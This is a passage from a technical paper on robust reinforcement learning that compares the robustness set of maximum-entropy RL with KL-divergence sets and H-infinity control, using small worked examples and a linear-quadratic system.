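Eysenbach and Levine left open how their set of dynamics relates to KL sets and to H-infinity control. A small example answers part of the question. Standard KL sets limit the divergence from the new dynamics to the nominal ones. Suppose the only action always leads to state A under the nominal dynamics but leads to state B one time in ten under the new ones. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the maximum-entropy measure, which is the logarithm of the summed ratios of nominal to new probabilities, rises only from ln 1 = 0 to ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11.

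Conversely, eliminating a one-in-a-million transition makes the maximum-entropy measure infinite, as noted earlier, but the KL divergence is only about one millionth. So in general, neither kind of set contains the other.

The maximum-entropy set is more closely related to sets defined by the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the nominal law to the new one. By the fourth step of the earlier proof, every law in the maximum-entropy set lies in a KL set of this kind, whose size is ε minus the total entropy of the actions and next states. But the simpler bound based on K already covers that KL set.

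H-infinity control limits how strongly a system amplifies disturbances by bounding the ratio of the total squared size of the states and controls to that of the disturbances. The bound holds for every disturbance sequence, however large, whereas a KL set gives the adversary a fixed budget. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, for example, shifting the next state by w uses w²/(2σ²) of that budget.

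The linear system used earlier to show unstable adversarial training also allows a direct comparison with maximum-entropy learning. Without an adversary, the best controller has K ≈ −5.2 and amplifies the squared disturbances by a factor of up to 1.54. The equilibrium controller with the adversary has K ≈ −5.5 and reduces this factor to 1.17. In a linear system with quadratic cost, an entropy bonus adds random noise to the ordinary optimal control but leaves its average response unchanged, so maximum-entropy learning keeps K at −5.2 and the factor at 1.54 at any temperature.
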